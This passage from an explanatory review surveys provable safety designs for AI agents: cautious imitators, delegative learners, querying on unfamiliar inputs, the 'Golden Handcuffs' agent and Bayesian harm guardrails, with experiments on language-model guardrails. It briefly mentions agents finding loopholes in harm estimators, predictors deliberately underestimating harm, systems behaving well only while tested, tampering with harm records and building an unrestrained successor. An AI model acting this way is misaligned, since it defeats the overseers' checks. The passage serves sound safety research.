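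A lower α admits more models to the leading group, which makes the imitator more cautious and more dependent on its mentor. The safety argument holds only while the true model is in the group. If that model has prior weight w, it stays in the group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With 1,024 equally likely models, an α of about one in 100,000 makes this lower bound about 99%. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. But the designers don't know the true model, so they have to estimate w, and the paper gives no general way to do that.

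While the true model is in the group, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. The mentor may also choose that action when queried, so if the imitator queries with probability q, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + q) times the mentor's. These factors multiply from round to round, so the imitator stays close to the mentor's behavior over a long run only if queries become rare.

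Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. The expected sum of q³ over all rounds is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A finite sum of cubes still allows endless queries. If q were 1/√t in round t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds and never stop asking.

Their main theorem is that any event, including a bad one, that would be extremely unlikely if the mentor chose every action is also unlikely with the imitator. An event the mentor would never cause does not happen. Both results hold as long as the true model stays in the leading group, and they assume that the environment and the mentor respond only to the actions, not to who chose them.

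These limits are far too weak to give practical assurance. With 1,024 models, two actions and α equal to w/100, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which does not restrict the number of queries until the imitator has run for that many rounds. The theorem limits the probability of a bad event in the first million rounds to below 100% only if the mentor's own chance of causing it is below about one in 10 to the power of 16 billion. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the limit on the sum of cubes grows with the fourth power of 1/w, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible. They argue informally that querying constantly at the start would help by raising the true model's weight, unless the wrong models deviate one at a time, as in Christiano's test case.

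### The travel agency

A small simulation gives a much better result than the theorem guarantees. The mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation is a list of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The mentor picks each feature at random, with a probability of "yes" that is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the client and the feature. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own.

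With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the mentor an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients ask for a recommendation in three steps out of eight on average, so the imitator queried the mentor on about 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading models gave one recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%. The true probability was 22%, and the imitator used the lowest of these estimates, 11%.

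If the models start with equal weights, the theorem limits the sum of cubes here to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The simulation suggests that the worst case is far from typical, but it includes only harmless models. Their differences show up repeatedly in ordinary recommendations, and none of them imitates the mentor perfectly until one chosen moment.

The same imitator could also restrain a reward-seeking agent. Cohen and colleagues, who ran the Mixtral experiment, prove that if the cautious imitator replaces the ordinary predictor and α is small enough, the agent is restrained at least as strongly as if it were required to stay close to the human directly. They sum up the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". Its drawback is that a human may have to stay available to answer queries.

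### Outperforming a safe but mediocre mentor

An imitator aims only to match its mentor, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can outperform its mentor. The mentor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward still within reach, and that in every state it has a probability greater than some small number ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. A surgeon who never does irreparable harm and picks the best technique slightly more than one time in 20 would qualify with an ε of 5%.

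The agent has N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. At the start of each time interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, if any surviving hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action, the agent lets the mentor act instead. Otherwise the agent acts, because a sane mentor takes only safe actions.

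A single unlikely hypothesis could make the agent keep querying for a very long time, so the agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. It may discard the true hypothesis this way. If all N hypotheses start with equal weight, the probability of that is at most N times the threshold. This bound is the threshold divided by the prior weight, as α/w is for the imitator.

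Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret that includes losses from falling into a trap. Each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by a constant γ, so the agent effectively plans over 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of queries grows as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million rounds, this suggests a loss of about 32,000 rounds' worth of reward and about 32 queries.

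However, both figures also grow with N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, that factor alone is about 32, which raises the possible loss to the whole million. Ignoring the remaining factors, the bound becomes informative only for horizons longer than N⁶ rounds, or about 10¹⁸ for 1,024 hypotheses. Designers also have to choose a horizon in advance, and the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states.

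### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Computing beliefs over hypotheses about the world is usually infeasible, and outside toy problems an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms therefore decide when to query the mentor by measuring how far the current input is from earlier inputs on which the mentor gave advice.

This relies on an assumption called local generalization, which says that using the mentor's action for one input on another causes a loss of at most L times the distance between the inputs. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing spots by size alone would break the assumption, and a suitable description would have to place these two spots far apart. The learner needs to know only the distance to the nearest relevant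 query, not L or the description.

Their 2025 paper builds the guarantee in three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

- From full feedback to sparse feedback: if a learner makes at most d errors when it sees every correct answer, a copy that queries at random on about k of T rounds, and learns only from those, makes at most dT/k errors on average.
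- From ordinary errors to catastrophic ones: the agent follows this learner in familiar situations and queries the mentor in all others. A situation is familiar if the mentor has already shown the proposed action within a distance r of it. Each remaining error then adds at most L · r to the risk of catastrophe.
- From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward: the same algorithm, without any change, also earns nearly as much as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

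If a million inputs lie on a line between 0 and 1, and L and d are both 1, the paper's settings give about 32,000 random queries and a distance r of 0.001. The learner makes about 32 errors, each of which adds at most 0.1% to the risk, so its total risk exceeds the mentor's by at most about 3.2%.

The number of queries about unfamiliar inputs is also limited. When the mentor confirms the proposed action, the new input is more than 0.001 away from every earlier input with that action, and only about 1,000 such inputs fit on the line. When the mentor chooses a different action, the query has prevented one of the learner's 32 errors.

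To get from safety to reward, Plaut and colleagues split the agent's loss into the part caused by worse actions and the part caused by reaching worse states. The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function measures how far the agent's course drifts from the mentor's. If the total drift is at most 3.2%, the agent loses on the order of 3.2% of the reward, or 32,000 out of a million.

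The bounds worsen quickly as inputs get more complex. With n numerical features per input, both the share of rounds in which the agent queries and the extra risk shrink only like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| Features (n) | Share of queries, and extra risk, over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring both down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
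| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The reason is that the mentor's advice has to cover the whole space of inputs, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm has the same weakness but balances extra risk against queries differently. With one feature and a million rounds, its extra risk is about 1% and it queries the mentor on about 10% of rounds.

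An X-ray image has far more than 100 numbers, so a usable version would need a very compact description of each case. Plaut and colleagues expect that collecting examples in advance could improve the bounds considerably. They also acknowledge that their algorithm measures distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody knows how to build.

### A prior that expects large losses

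The "Golden Handcuffs" agent by Ebtekar and Cohen is a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward and needs no measure of distance. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for environments that can also give a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects little benefit from trying anything new and sees a risk of a large loss.

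A mentor takes over for one round whenever the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, this happens if the agent assigns a probability of 0.2% to a future reward of −1,000. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, so that it learns from good strategies it would not have tried. These handovers become longer and less frequent over time.

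The safety theorem covers events that a short program can recognise. For any such event that has never happened, the prior includes environments that match the real one until the event and then give −L forever. These hypotheses make the agent cautious, although hypotheses of the same form made the ordinary imitator unsafe as a restraint on reward-seeking agents. If the event takes K bits to describe and L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the agent will never trigger the event before a mentor has.

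Even then, under the theorem, the agent can follow the mentor's example and trigger the event independently only after the event has occurred roughly L/2^(K+C) times, up to a logarithmic factor. After each of those earlier occurrences, a mentor takes over and can shut the agent down.

The second theorem limits how often the agent underperforms. Ebtekar and Cohen show that its regret, the number of the first T rounds in which switching to the best mentor would raise its expected future reward by ε or more, is at most of order T^(2/3+ε), for any small ε. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of them. The comparison starts from the agent's situation at the time, so the safety theorem has to provide the protection from disasters.

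Caution makes the agent expensive to supervise. The expected number of safety takeovers is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, that is about seven million. Doubling L extends the protection to events with descriptions one bit longer, and also doubles this limit.

The random handovers to mentors also become less frequent only slowly. Under the paper's schedule with γ = 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around the millionth round, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

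Ebtekar and Cohen list several other limitations. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, and even a simplified version would be very slow. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it might never achieve anything its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who takes control of the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

### Blocking actions that might do harm

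*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a guardrail that examines each proposed action. The paper compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. The member who holds it might be outvoted, but the committee will never underestimate the danger if it always follows the member who expects the most harm.

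The guardrail uses estimates only from a leading group of theories, defined with α in the same way as the imitator's, so that absurd theories can't block everything. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is below δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the group's highest estimate, for any action in any round. If the true theory has a 20-bit description and δ is 1%, α has to be below about one in 100 million.

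The theorem for independent draws from one distribution has a simpler rule, in which the guardrail uses the single theory with the highest product of current weight and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate of the chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, so an operator could not tell when the guardrail had become reliable.

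Bengio and colleagues do not limit how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions, though they mention a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour as a possible remedy. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post about the paper, Bengio contrasts the approach with safety tests, which are spot checks and can miss a system that behaves well only while being tested. More computing power, which usually makes an AI more dangerous, should also improve the estimates of harm. But an agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the program that estimates their risk.

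### How small risks per decision add up

The chance δ that the guarantee fails covers all rounds together, but the guardrail's threshold applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions is about 93%. Keeping the total chance of harm below 1% over a million actions would require a threshold of about one in 100 million. The agent could then take an action only if its chance of harm were below that threshold under every theory in the leading group.

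A designer could also use these estimates to enforce an error budget. The guardrail would add up its upper estimates for the actions it allows, and permit nothing further once the sum reached 1%. The total chance of harm would then be at most 1% plus δ, however the risk was spread over the rounds. The agent might use up the budget very quickly, especially if the estimates were too high.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. The reward from an arm depends on which of its ten features match a hidden pattern, plus random noise. There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at first. An episode lasts for up to 25 actions and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. Profit and safety conflict because the best arms are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

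Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on α:

- With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. It usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one.
- With α in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages all theories by their current weights.

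Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions with a 10% threshold, because the risks added up. For a 95% guarantee with 1,024 patterns, α has to be below about one in 20,000, which is in the very cautious range. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the guarantee is compatible with useful behaviour, although results might be better on a problem whose best actions are less dangerous.

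*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design, in which the system withholds an answer if giving it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7.

The paper addresses the risk that the predictor might deliberately underestimate harm. Such a predictor would have to give coordinated wrong answers to many questions. Predictors like this should be rare, and the proposed training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues use assumptions of this kind to derive a low probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The result does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and it measures harm by the best beliefs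 the data support, which may be wrong. It therefore does not replace the 2024 bound on the true chance of harm.

### Unsafe, slow or absent mentors

The five guarantees limit different quantities and fail in different ways:

| Design | What the guarantee limits | Role of the prior | If the mentor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator | Probability of events the mentor would make very unlikely | α must be well below w, and the limit on queries grows like 1/w⁴ | It copies the mentor's dangerous habits |
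| Delegative learner | Reward lost compared with the best policy | N equally likely hypotheses, with a factor of N^1.5 | It treats the mentor's dangerous actions as safe |
| Querying when inputs are unfamiliar | Risk and lost reward compared with the mentor | None, but the mentor's policy must come from a known, learnable class | It becomes about as unsafe as the mentor |
| Golden Handcuffs | First occurrences of simple events, and rounds worse than the best mentor | Safety takeovers grow with ln(1/w), and L grows exponentially with the event's description | The mentor can trigger the event, and repeated examples remove the protection |
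| Bayesian guardrail | Chance of harm from each action | α must be below δ · w | It has no mentor, but relies on correct information about harm |

The logarithmic bound in the fourth row grows much more slowly than the fourth-power bound in the first. If the true hypothesis took a trillion bits to describe, the takeover limit would be multiplied by about 700 billion, while the imitator's bound would have trillions of digits. But the two agents learn under different conditions. The Golden Handcuffs agent learns about its environment from every round, whereas the imitator learns about its mentor only when the mentor acts.

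A faulty record of harm is a problem for the guardrail, much as an unsafe mentor is for an agent that defers to one. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records will show harm. The two make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the records, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If α is low enough, both theories stay in the leading group, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harm.

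The proofs for all four designs with a mentor assume that the mentor acts in the same round, so none of the designs allows for delay. A hospital can hold an order until a pharmacist is free, but a surgical robot may have no safe way to wait. Copies of the Golden Handcuffs agent that encountered the same unprecedented event would also all need a mentor at once, like Waymo's robotaxis during the power cut.

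If there is no mentor, the imitator has no action to take with its leftover probability, and the other agents have nobody to act for them in doubtful cases. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning, but their model does not cover this kind of learning.

### Tests on large language models

Experiments on large models have tested simpler versions of these ideas, without the lists of hypotheses that the proofs require. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studied the simplest version, in which an agent may quit a task. It compared 12 language models under three kinds of prompt on 144 high-stakes scenarios from ToolEmu, a test of how agents use simulated software tools. Agents instructed to quit when a task seemed too risky were substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. Each model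 used its own judgement to decide when to quit, so the result places no limit on the risks that a model fails to notice.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails closer to Bengio's. A language model predicted the consequences of each action before the agent took it, and the guardrail sent the action back for revision if the prediction included a safety violation. The table gives a safety score out of 100 for office-style digital tasks and the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

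| Model | Digital safety score, without and with guardrail | Safely completed household tasks, without and with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 and 85.1 | 23.0% and 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 and 72.2 | 20.4% and 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 and 74.5 | 28.3% and 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 and 78.3 | 27.5% and 26.0% |

The guardrail improved safety on digital tasks for all four models, but on household tasks it clearly helped only one. It used about 6.3 times as many tokens on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. When the predictions were only advice, two of the models became less safe on digital tasks. Agents that asked for a prediction on those tasks usually changed their planned action, but by the study's measure the change improved safety in at most 20% of cases.

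Zhao and colleagues also examined the predictions separately and found that a predictor could be right about most actions and still miss many of the risky ones, because most actions were harmless. Its warnings became much less reliable for later steps. Bengio's proof avoids this problem by taking the highest estimate from a group of theories that includes the true one, whereas these guardrails relied on a single prediction.

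Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions. Having to reconsider an action may have helped the agents, regardless of the warning's content. Correct predictions did not guarantee a safe outcome. Even when the researchers checked individual predictions beforehand in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, agents still violated safety rules later in the task.
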